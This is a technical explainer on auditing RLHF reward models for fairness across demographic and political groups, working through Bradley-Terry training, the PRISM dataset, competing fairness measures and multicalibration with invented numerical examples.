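# Auditing reward models for fairness across demographic and political groups

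## What a reward model learns, and from whom

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

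People do not all want the same answers, though. A reward model can predict one group's choices well and another's badly, and an average over everybody will hide the difference. Researchers who audit reward models for fairness break the results down by age, religion, ethnicity, country or political leaning to find such gaps. The gaps they can find depend on what the training data record about the people who made the choices, and on what the auditor compares.

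### From one choice to a trained model

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides RLHF into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of dialogue or instruction-following to produce a reference model. Next, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the rater, picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair, and developers train the reward model on a large collection of these pairs. Finally, developers use the reward model's scores to further train the language model, now called the policy.

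Take a single invented pair. The prompt comes from someone who has left their parents' religion and wonders whether to tell them. Answer A recommends telling them soon, answer B recommends waiting, and the rater picks A. Suppose the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. To compare scores with a choice, the training procedure needs a probability, and it gets one from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

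P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%. The difference of 0.5 in the example gives 62%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the answer the rater picked. Here the loss is 0.47. If the rater had picked B, which had a probability of 38%, the loss would have been 0.97 and training would have changed the scores more. Training repeats this over the whole dataset, adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

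The loss formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would not change the loss. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and comparing answers to different prompts is less reliable than comparing two answers to the same prompt. Some audits depend on comparisons across prompts.

The reward model then goes to work on the policy. In the standard version, training pushes the policy to maximise

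average score of its answers − β × (its divergence from the reference model)

where the divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) keeps the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of high scores, and β sets how strongly. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: its odds of writing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((score of A − score of B)/β). A small β therefore turns a modest difference in score into a very large difference in behaviour.

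Some training methods need less compute. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which developers sample many answers to each prompt, use the reward model to filter out the low-scoring ones, and fine-tune the language model on the rest. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. But the paper notes that the better-performing versions of these methods still use a reward model to label new answers.

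How a reward model is used matters for an auditor. If it only picks the best of several samples, only the order of its scores matters. Under the penalised objective above, the size of the difference between scores matters too, because it appears in the exponent. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) states that any two reward models with the same rankings will produce the same trained language model, but this is true only in the first case.

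### What the loss leaves out

Each record in the training data contains a prompt, the answer the rater picked and the answer the rater passed over. Nothing in it identifies the rater. Song and colleagues point out that neither the preference data nor the Bradley-Terry model explicitly accounts for groups. This omission is a choice, because the loss can easily be written to include the user. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tuned language models to individual people with a variant of DPO, adds the user to each record as a fourth entry and lets the model's output depend on it. Without that entry, the loss is the ordinary one.

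When groups of raters disagree, the ordinary loss fits the reward model to their pooled choices. Suppose many raters compare the same two answers to the earlier question about the parents. Three quarters belong to a group whose members pick A 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a group whose members pick A only 30% of the time. Overall, A wins 67.5% of the choices. The loss is lowest when the formula gives exactly that probability, which means a score difference of about 0.73. The reward model then ranks A first for everybody, which agrees with 80% of the first group's choices and 30% of the second's.

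If the pool has equal numbers from both groups, raters still choose A 55% of the time, so the reward model still ranks A first and the agreement rates stay at 80% for the first group and 30% for the second. The ranking flips only when the second group makes up more than 60% of the raters. The rates then become 20% and 70%, so either ranking of these two answers conflicts with most of one group's choices.

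The change does affect the policy, however. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1. The policy's odds of writing A are then about 1,500 to 1 with the unbalanced pool and about 7 to 1 with the balanced pool. (With β at 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' own split.) A two-to-one majority among raters can thus become near-certainty in the finished chatbot, and a count of agreements will not detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

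This pair is a constructed example to show the mechanism. On many prompts the groups will agree, and the missing entry then harms nobody. A reward model can also pick up group differences through the prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues observe that users sort themselves loosely by what they ask, so a model that has never seen a user's identity can still learn which answers suit the sort of person who asks a given question. This helps only when groups ask different questions, not when they want different answers to the same one.

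### Who did the choosing

For most reward models, outsiders cannot tell who the raters were. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes "limited visibility" into the annotators behind most of the data, beyond scattered documentation and general surveys of crowd work. The pools that developers have described were small. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares several early and widely known RLHF studies. In the 2022 paper on the method behind Claude, 28 raters, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. The 2022 paper on the method behind ChatGPT had 40 raters, of whom 19 answered questions about themselves. Of those 19, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States.

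Counts like these describe only the pool of raters as a whole, so they can't be used to measure how well a reward model predicts the choices of, say, its older or Muslim raters. That requires a profile of the rater behind each choice. Most public preference datasets don't link choices to profiles, and many lack even an anonymous identifier to show which choices came from the same person. A few datasets come closer. OpenAssistant Conversations asked contributors for optional demographic details, and DICES, a dataset of safety judgements, describes the several raters of each conversation.

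Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to fill this gap, and much of the evidence on group differences comes from it. In November and December 2023, they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person completed a survey about their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, country, command of English, and what they wanted from an AI model. Then 1,396 of them talked with language models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two related to their values, and two on a subject that divides people in their community or country.

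The participant wrote the opening prompt and saw up to four answers from different models, out of a set of 21. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its answers at every later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, with each rating linked to the rater's survey profile. An auditor can turn the ratings into preference pairs by comparing them two at a time, so four rated answers yield six pairs. The preferred answer is harder to predict in pairs from later turns, because both answers come from the same model and their ratings are closer together.

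Kirk and colleagues also used the data to test whether it matters who chooses the model. They let different samples of participants pick their favourite among the 21 models, then checked how much the rest of the population liked the pick. In the US sample, when men chose, people who were not men tended to be worse off. When 100 white participants chose, the population as a whole did better than when 100 representative participants chose, but non-white participants did worse. No model pleased everyone, since even the best one came top in its set of four only 45% of the time.

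PRISM is much broader than earlier datasets, but its participants are not representative of the world's population. About 65% described themselves as white, 59% were native English speakers, 59% had a university degree, and 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Some of this is deliberate, because the researchers wanted samples matched to the census in those two countries. Nearly all the text is in English. Some religious groups are very small, with 31 Muslims, 5 Hindus and 4 Sikhs. Most participants born in Africa or the Middle East come from a single country in each region, with 91 of the 118 born in Africa coming from South Africa and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East coming from Israel. The survey's standard questions also don't cover party or ideology, so auditing by political group requires other data.

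An auditor can use PRISM to test a reward model trained on ratings from other, anonymous people. The model scores PRISM's answers, and the auditor compares the scores with what PRISM's participants preferred. The auditor can find gaps between groups this way without profiles of the original raters, but cannot trace the gaps to those raters. Li and colleagues suggest that gaps by country and ethnicity may come from an uneven supply of raters around the world. This is a reasonable guess, but their data cannot confirm it.

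### Three questions under one name

Audits of reward-model fairness do not all measure the same thing. Some measure how often the model agrees with the choices that a group's members made. Li and colleagues, for example, use PRISM to compute the share of each group's preference pairs that the reward model ranks as the group's raters did. A low share suggests that a policy trained on the model's scores will give members of that group answers they like less.

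Other audits test whether the reward model gives lower scores to text written by or about the group, without using the group's own choices. Mire and colleagues score the same content in White Mainstream English and in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. Li and colleagues, in a second part of their paper, have a language model answer controversial questions as a member of each group and then score the answers. Song and colleagues treat academic disciplines as groups and compare average scores for abstracts from eight fields, assuming that fairness requires equal averages. (Each abstract answers a different prompt, so this is one of the comparisons that the Bradley-Terry formula only loosely constrains.) A low score in any of these audits means that training will push the policy away from a way of writing or a point of view, whether or not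 the group's members wanted to read it from a chatbot.

To compare a reward model with public opinion, Yang takes questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, has the model score every answer option, converts the scores into percentages, and measures how close these are to the percentage of each group that chose each option. This comparison does include political groups, because Pew asks about party and ideology. But what a person tells a pollster about immigration is not the same as what that person wants a chatbot to say about it. A conservative and a liberal could both prefer an answer that sets out the arguments and takes no side.

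So the three questions can have different answers for the same reward model. Agreement, for instance, covers only the answers that raters were shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a rater cannot express a preference for an answer nobody offered, and they built the larger Community Alignment dataset partly for this reason. A reward model might rank the available answers just as religious raters do and still give a low score to a religious answer that was not among them.

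Published figures point the same way. Four reward models appear both in Li and colleagues' audit of agreement and in Mire and colleagues' audit of dialect:

| Reward model | Agreement gap between ethnic groups, in percentage points (Li and colleagues) | Preference for White Mainstream English, machine-translated pairs (Mire and colleagues) | The same, human-written pairs (Mire and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
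| tulu-v2.5-13b | 6.9 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 6.2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 5.8 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 4.2 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The agreement gap is the difference in agreement between the ethnic group whose choices the model predicts best and the one whose choices it predicts worst. The dialect figures are effect sizes (score differences in standard deviations), and a positive number means the mainstream version scored higher. tulu-v2.5-13b looks the least fair of the four on agreement, but it has the smallest preference for mainstream English in the machine-translated text. Eurus-RM-7b has nearly the largest preference in that text, though it looks the fairest on agreement.

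Four models are very few, and the two audits compare different groups. The worst-predicted ethnic group may not be Black participants, and many Black participants do not write in African American Language. The last column gives another reason for caution, because most of the dialect effect disappears when people rather than software wrote the text. Still, anyone who ran only one of these audits would have picked the wrong model by the other's standard. We don't know how these four models would perform on opinion surveys, because Yang tested seven other models.

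## Ways to define a gap between groups

Researchers wrote most fairness definitions for classifiers, which predict a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The definitions also apply to reward models, because a reward model predicts whether the rater picked the first answer in each preference pair. But "yes" has a fixed meaning for loan repayment, while in a preference pair it depends on which answer happened to be listed first. Under some of the definitions, the result can change if the answers are reordered.

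A hypothetical example with two groups can illustrate all of these definitions. Group A makes up 80% of the raters, and its members pick answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 20%, and its members pick answer 1 with probability 0.2. Together they pick answer 1 in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of cases. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled choices, here called the pooled model, assigns answer 1 a 76% chance of being picked and ranks it first for everyone.

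### Counting agreements

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a group's answer pairs that the model ranks the same way as the group's raters. For the pooled model it is 90% in group A and 20% in group B. A model that gave answer 1 only a 51% chance of being preferred would have the same rates. Li and colleagues' formula counts a rater who scores two answers equally as preferring the one listed second, so it is better to drop tied pairs.

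The agreement gap is the highest agreement rate minus the lowest, which is 70 points here. A gap of zero means that the model agrees with every group equally often, even if that is rarely. A model that ranked answers by tossing a coin would agree with each group 50% of the time and have no gap. Reversing the pooled model's ranking would change the rates to 10% and 80%, which leaves the gap at 70 points but makes A the badly served group.

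Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the groups' agreement rates, which is 20% for the pooled model, 10% for the reversed one and 50% for the coin. No model that treats all raters alike can beat the coin on this pair, so an auditor who looked only at worst-group accuracy would recommend the coin, even though it lowers group A's agreement rate from 90% under the pooled model to 50%. A perfect score requires the model to predict every choice in every group, but in practice a single group whose members split evenly will keep the score near 50% whatever the model does. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, proposed versions of both measures for ranking systems, either limiting the gap or making the lowest accuracy as high as possible.

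All three numbers are averages over many pairs, and an average can hide a serious conflict. Suppose one pair in ten is like the example, and on the other nine the model agrees with both groups 90% of the time. Group A's overall rate is then 90% and group B's is 83%. That 7-point gap is about as large as the biggest ethnic gap among the four models compared earlier. The same gap could come from slightly worse predictions for group B on every pair, which would be a much milder problem.

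### Equal scores

Demographic parity, in its original form, means that a decision is statistically independent of the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two older objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect prediction of who will repay violates it.

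The second objection applies to the example. The pooled model gives answer 1 the same 76% for raters from both groups, so it satisfies parity while disagreeing with four out of five choices in group B. A group-conditioned model that gave the correct 90% for group A and 20% for group B would miss parity by 70 points.

Song and colleagues apply parity to texts instead of raters by requiring that each group's writing get the same average score. Their definition assumes that the texts are equally good. Without that assumption, a difference in scores could come from a difference in quality.

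Reward scores have no fixed zero, which also makes it hard to compare gaps across models. Song and colleagues divide the largest difference between two academic fields by the model's average score, but that average could be almost anything. Their results include 262.9% for one model and −111.5% for another. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is among the fairest by this measure, at 12.5%, but has the second-largest differences of the eight models when they compare the differences between fields with the spread of scores within each field. Their conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest therefore depends on the choice of divisor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by accuracy on unseen pairs, calibration and later behaviour instead.

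Even a real difference in scores between groups may not affect what a model learns in training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the demographic details in the prompt. The reward model scored the answer about 0.24 higher under a white or male prompt. This constant bonus has no effect on GRPO, a training method that compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. Only the part of a difference that varies between answers can change what the policy learns. The paper also found a smaller difference of this kind. Answers scored about 0.09 higher (for race) or 0.15 higher (for gender) under the prompt they were written for.

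Narasimhan and colleagues define parity without comparing texts across prompts. When a text from one group is ranked against a text from another for the same query, each group's text should come first half the time. Their example is ranking French and Mexican restaurants for students who want cheap food. Parity would give both cuisines an equal chance of coming first, even if one were usually cheaper.

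### Equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds to meet these objections. The prediction may depend on the group, but only through the true outcome. For preference pairs it becomes two conditions:

P(model ranks answer 1 first | rater picked answer 1) is the same in every group
P(model ranks answer 1 first | rater picked answer 2) is the same in every group

A model gets a perfect score if it treats raters who made the same choice alike, whichever group they belong to. The pooled model does this because it ranks answer 1 first for everyone, so all the probabilities are 100%. Hardt and colleagues themselves note that any constant prediction passes. The conditions don't reflect that most of group B picked answer 2, for which the model is always wrong.

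If the auditor lists every pair in both orders, the label "answer 1" carries no information, and both conditions of equalised odds become equal agreement rates. Narasimhan and colleagues similarly find that, for rankings, equalised odds is no different from the weaker equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for "yes" cases. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (2021) adds that the two differ only in how they handle ties. Equalised odds is therefore useful as a separate measure only when the order carries information. For example, if answer 1 is always the one with religious advice, an auditor can check whether the model agrees equally often with religious and non-religious raters who preferred that answer.

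Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines demographic parity using the average probability that the model gives to the answer the rater picked, which is a soft agreement rate. For the pooled model, this rate is 0.71 in group A and 0.34 in group B, so a model with perfect parity in the usual sense has a gap of 36 points under this definition. The paper's equalised odds condition separates pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly, instead of by what the rater chose. In the example, the picked answer has a probability of 0.76 whenever the model is right and 0.24 whenever it is wrong, in both groups. The gap is therefore zero, even though the model is wrong four times as often as it is right for group B.

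### Calibration within a group

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups. For preference pairs, a model is calibrated within a group if the group's raters pick answer 1 in a fraction p of its pairs where the model gives answer 1 a probability p.

The pooled model is perfectly calibrated over all raters, since it predicts 76% and 76% pick answer 1. Within the groups it is 14 points too low for A and 56 points too high for B. The errors cancel exactly once the groups have their weights, because 0.8 × 14 and 0.2 × 56 both equal 11.2. A small group can therefore have a very large error without any trace in the overall figure. (Multicalibration extends the requirement to many overlapping groups at once.)

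On real data, auditors usually compute the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and average these differences. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes it on pairs listed in both orders. If the preferred answer always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every bin.

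A model can be perfectly calibrated for every group and still be unable to rank answers. If the data includes every pair in both orders, the answer listed first wins exactly half the time in every group, so a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated.

### Each group's own ceiling

A group-conditioned model could rank answer 1 first for group A and answer 2 first for group B. It would agree with 90% of A's choices and 80% of B's. No model that knows only the group can do better, because the remaining disagreement is among the group's own members. This gives each group a ceiling:

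ceiling = average over pairs of the larger of p and 1 − p

where p is the probability that a member of the group picks answer 1. The pooled model is at the ceiling for group A and 60 points below it for group B. Of the 70-point agreement gap, then, 60 points come from ranking the pair wrongly for B, and 10 points would remain under the best possible group-conditioned model.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) provides the theory behind this comparison. It splits a group's error into noise (error that even the best predictor leaves), bias (error from a model that cannot fit the group) and variance (error from training on one limited sample). It proves that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the errors without using extra information or deliberately departing from the best prediction. In the example, the group-conditioned model could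 close its last 10 points only by ranking the pair wrongly for one rater in eight from group A, which would not benefit anyone in group B.

Separating the gap into bias, variance and noise also helps in choosing a remedy. More data from the group can reduce variance, and measuring additional attributes of the raters can reduce noise. Group B's 60 points are bias, so collecting more choices without recording each rater's group would not reduce them.

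Ceilings are hard to measure, however, because p is unknown, and estimating it requires several members of the same group to judge the same pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and uses the share of raters in the majority as that pair's ceiling. The average ceiling is 74.1%, and the paper describes absolute accuracy as misleading on its own.

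This estimate of the ceiling is too high when a group has few raters. Five people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 69%, although the true ceiling is 50%, and a single person always produces 100%. Groups with few raters would therefore look more united than they are, and their shortfalls would look larger. Ceilings cannot be estimated this way from PRISM, because each participant rated answers in their own conversations. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which compares the ratings of language models with those of demographic groups, shows that the number of raters can distort real results. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each item, the gaps for base models (those without instruction training) shrank substantially, and a few changed sign.

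The same level of disagreement within a group can also arise in different ways. In group B, one in five choices goes to answer 1. Perhaps a fifth of the members always want answer 1, or every member picks it one time in five, or 40% have no preference and choose at random while the rest all want answer 2. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous, forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many choices are collected.

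Asking the same person twice can help show whether disagreement within group B comes from fixed differences in taste or from raters wavering. Two different members of the group will disagree 32% of the time. One person asked twice will never disagree with themselves if tastes are fixed, but will do so 32% of the time if everyone wavers in the same way. A personalised reward model could reach 100% accuracy in group B if tastes are fixed, but no model could exceed 80% if everyone wavers this way. Offering a "no preference" option also reveals which raters are indifferent.

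### Why one model cannot fit a mixture

The pooled model's problem will not go away with a larger model or more data of the same kind. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove this for any single Bradley-Terry model when preferences come from a mixture of groups. If there are K groups and each supplies at least a share ρ of the choices on every prompt, then

loss ≥ 2 × ρ × K × (variance of the groups' probabilities) + (loss if each group had its own correct model)

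The proof first splits the loss into the groups' own uncertainty and the divergence between each group's probability and the model's. Each divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, by Pinsker's inequality. Replacing every group's share with the smallest share, ρ, can only lower the total. The squared differences are then smallest when the model's probability equals the mean of the groups' probabilities, which leaves the variance of those probabilities. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the reward function, so no reward function can achieve a lower loss.

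For the invented pair, separate correct models would have an average loss of 0.36. The variance term adds 0.10, so the lower bound on the pooled model's loss is 0.46. Its actual loss is 0.55, so the true excess is 0.19, about twice what the theorem guarantees. Most of the excess falls on group B's raters, for whom the pooled model's average loss is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

The theorem's bound can become uninformative when applied to a whole dataset, because Shen and colleagues average each group's probabilities over the pairs of answers to a prompt before they take the variance. If both answers are independent samples from the same language model, either one is equally likely to come first, so every group's average is exactly one half and the variance is zero. The excess loss on each pair remains, and it appears in the line of the proof before the averaging step.

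A model can also have excess loss and still rank the answers correctly. If group B picked answer 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, a single model would still give the wrong probability for each group, but it would rank the pair as the majority of each group does, and both groups would be at their ceilings.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model and a group's own model. The bound grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinct. In the example, group A's own model would have a score difference of 2.20 and group B's would have −1.39, while the pooled model has 1.15. The pooled model is therefore off by about 1.0 for A and 2.5 for B.

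Even if group B felt so strongly that its members never picked answer 1, the pooled rate would only fall from 76% to 72%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that with more than two answers, the pooled model approaches a ranking by Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this ranking can differ from the one that would give people the highest average benefit.

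Shen and colleagues' experiments show the effect on real comparisons, though their "groups" are criteria such as humour and scientific rigour, not groups of people. On one dataset, a single reward model ranked 88% of the humour pairs correctly but only 33% of the rigour pairs. A mixture of ten reward models, with a router that received a description of the criterion, ranked 91% and 81% correctly. The mixture raised average accuracy from 66% to 82% on this dataset, but only from 76% to 78% on a second. The researchers had removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed, so ordinary preference data probably contain less conflict than theirs.

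### Which definitions conflict

The table compares the pooled model with its reversed version, which gives answer 1 a probability of 24%, and with the group-conditioned model. Differences and errors are in percentage points.

| Measure | Pooled model | Reversed model | Group-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, A and B | 90% and 20% | 10% and 80% | 90% and 80% |
| Agreement gap | 70 | 70 | 10 |
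| Worst-group accuracy | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Demographic parity gap, on the probability of answer 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Equalised odds gap, with the order fixed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Calibration error, A and B | 14 and 56 | 66 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Shortfall from the ceiling, A and B | 0 and 60 | 80 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Demographic parity and equalised odds both favour the models that fail one of the groups. Some of the conflict between fairness definitions is unavoidable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated within each group and also give people with the same outcome the same average probability across groups only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Here the base rate is b, the share of a group that picks answer 1.

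A line of algebra shows why. Let y be the average probability of answer 1 among raters who picked it, and x the average among those who did not. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to b, so b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b). The right-hand side is 9 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The same x and y can't satisfy both groups' equations unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

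Listing every pair in both orders makes b one half in every group, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. The conflict then comes from differences in how united the groups are. The group-conditioned model gives the picked answer an average probability of 0.82 in group A and 0.68 in group B because A's members agree with each other more. Equalising these figures while keeping the model calibrated would require making its predictions for A less informative, for instance by predicting a flat 50% on 44% of A's pairs. When groups differ in internal agreement, a model can be calibrated and have a small shortfall, but equal agreement rates require worse predictions for the more united group.

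An auditor who prefers the ceiling comparison for this reason still has to choose the groups. If the auditor merges A and B into one group, the merged group's ceiling is 76%. The pooled model reaches that ceiling exactly and is perfectly calibrated, so the audit no longer reveals group B's problem.

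## Calibration across many overlapping groups

A model can look well calibrated on a broad group when its errors within that group cancel out, as they did in the merged group. Multicalibration is stricter and requires the model to be calibrated on every group in a long list. The groups may overlap, so a single choice can count towards "older raters", "women" and "older women". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will repay a mortgage. For a reward model, the prediction is the probability that the rater picks answer 1.

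### What the definition requires

A model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it passes the same test on every group. A group might be all pairs whose prompts concern religion. Among the pairs in a group for which the model predicts v, the true probability of picking answer 1 must average within α of v. The model may fail on up to a fraction α of the group, because rare predictions have too few pairs to check.

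Sorting pairs by the model's prediction matters because errors can cancel out in a group's average. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair in the group, and a model predicts 100% for half the pairs and 0% for the rest. Its average prediction of 50% is right, but it is off by 50 points on every pair.

The number of groups also matters, because each narrower group can expose errors that cancel out in a broader one. If every pair were its own group, the model would have to be perfect, and no finite dataset would be enough to train or verify such a model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a simple rule can pick out, such as combinations of four attributes, and that each make up some minimum share of the data.

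### Correcting one group at a time

Their procedure starts by predicting 50% for every pair and divides the predictions into bands, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. The pairs in a given group and band form a cell. For each cell, the procedure compares the average prediction with the share of raters who picked answer 1. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the cell by the difference so that the two match. It skips very small cells and stops when a full pass over all groups and bands finds nothing to correct. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that starts from an existing model and always corrects the cell where a correction would help most.

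In this invented example, prompts about religion and prompts about family form two overlapping groups. A prompt about leaving one's parents' religion would belong to both. Answer 1 is always the longer answer, and the model starts by predicting 70% for every pair. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the pairs.

| Prompts about | Raters who picked answer 1 | Start | After correcting religion | After correcting family | After the second pass |
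|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither topic | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Religion only | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Family only | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 40% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Squared error, all pairs | | 0.2600 | 0.2400 | 0.2350 | 0.2325 |

Raters picked answer 1 on 50% of the religion prompts, so all of those predictions drop by 20 points. The family prompts now fall into two bands, 70% and 50%, and both are 10 points too high. Correcting them completes the first pass. The prompts about religion alone are still at 50% when they should be at 60%, which a second pass fixes.

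The last row shows why the procedure has to stop. Squared error is the average of (outcome − prediction)², where the outcome is 1 if the rater picked answer 1 and 0 otherwise. Let e be the outcome minus the prediction for one pair, and d the average of e over a cell. Shifting the cell's predictions by d changes each pair's squared error from e² to e² − 2de + d². Averaged over the cell, that is a change of −2d² + d² = −d², so over the whole dataset

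fall in squared error = (the cell's share of all pairs) × d²

The first correction covered half the pairs and moved their predictions by 0.2, so it reduced the squared error by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If the procedure corrects only cells that contain at least 1% of the pairs and are off by at least 5 points, each correction reduces the squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. A model that predicts 50% everywhere starts with a squared error of 0.25, so it needs at most 10,000 corrections, and usually far fewer.

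This also means that multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model can be made multicalibrated with a squared error at most 6α higher. Equal agreement rates have no such guarantee, since they can require worse predictions for the more united group. But a lower squared error doesn't always mean more agreement, because a correction changes the ranking only when it moves a prediction across 50%. In the example, this happens only for prompts about both topics, where the agreement rate rises from 40% to 60%.

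### Groups that single attributes hide

The procedure corrected the overlap between religion and family although nobody had listed it as a group. That was partly luck, since the first correction happened to move the overlapping prompts into a band of their own. Consider these agreement rates for four equally large groups of raters, again invented:

| | Religious | Not religious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
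| Older | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Younger | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| All | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Audits by age and by religion each find no gap, but the model does no better than chance for half the raters. If it gives its preferred answer a 65% probability on every pair, it is perfectly calibrated for older, younger, religious and non-religious raters, but 15 points off for every combination of age and religion. The correction procedure would change nothing if its list contained only the groups defined by age alone or religion alone.

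Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, and so accepts half of each race and each gender. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real datasets.

Errors that cancel like this also occur in language-model research. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studies a system that predicts whether a chatbot's answer is correct, after calibrating it by topic. On computer-security questions where the system was 70–80% confident, its average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But when the chatbot's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the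 rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning to the calibration cut squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question sets.

Kearns and colleagues propose requiring fairness on every group that a chosen kind of rule can define, including groups defined by combinations of attributes. They multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, and the product must stay below a limit. In the table, older religious raters are a quarter of the population and 15 points above the average, so their product is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

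This weighting keeps the test statistically feasible, but it also allows large gaps for small groups. PRISM's 31 Muslim participants are about 2% of its 1,500 people, so a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap would allow them an actual gap of 48 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead apply the same tolerance to every group above a minimum size and guarantee nothing for smaller groups.

### Searching thousands of groups

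If a group's definition can include or leave out each of ten attributes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups. Kearns and colleagues note that the sample needed to check them all grows with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups, and with one over the square of the error allowed.

An auditor can measure one group's agreement rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 740 independent choices. This rough estimate uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. To be equally confident about all 1,024 groups at once, the auditor needs about 2,100 choices from each. The main difficulty is collecting that many from a small group. If the group supplies 2% of the data, the whole dataset needs over 100,000 choices, and more if the same people made many of them, because one person's choices are not independent.

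Multicalibration needs still more data because it splits every group into bands. With ten bands, the same calculation gives about 2,600 choices per band. The bands also shift with every correction, so a procedure that keeps reusing the same data can start fitting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one record can influence the result. The sample size their guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. This is a worst-case requirement, and practical methods use much less data. Detommaso and colleagues report that the basic procedure overfits in practice because some cells contain very few examples.

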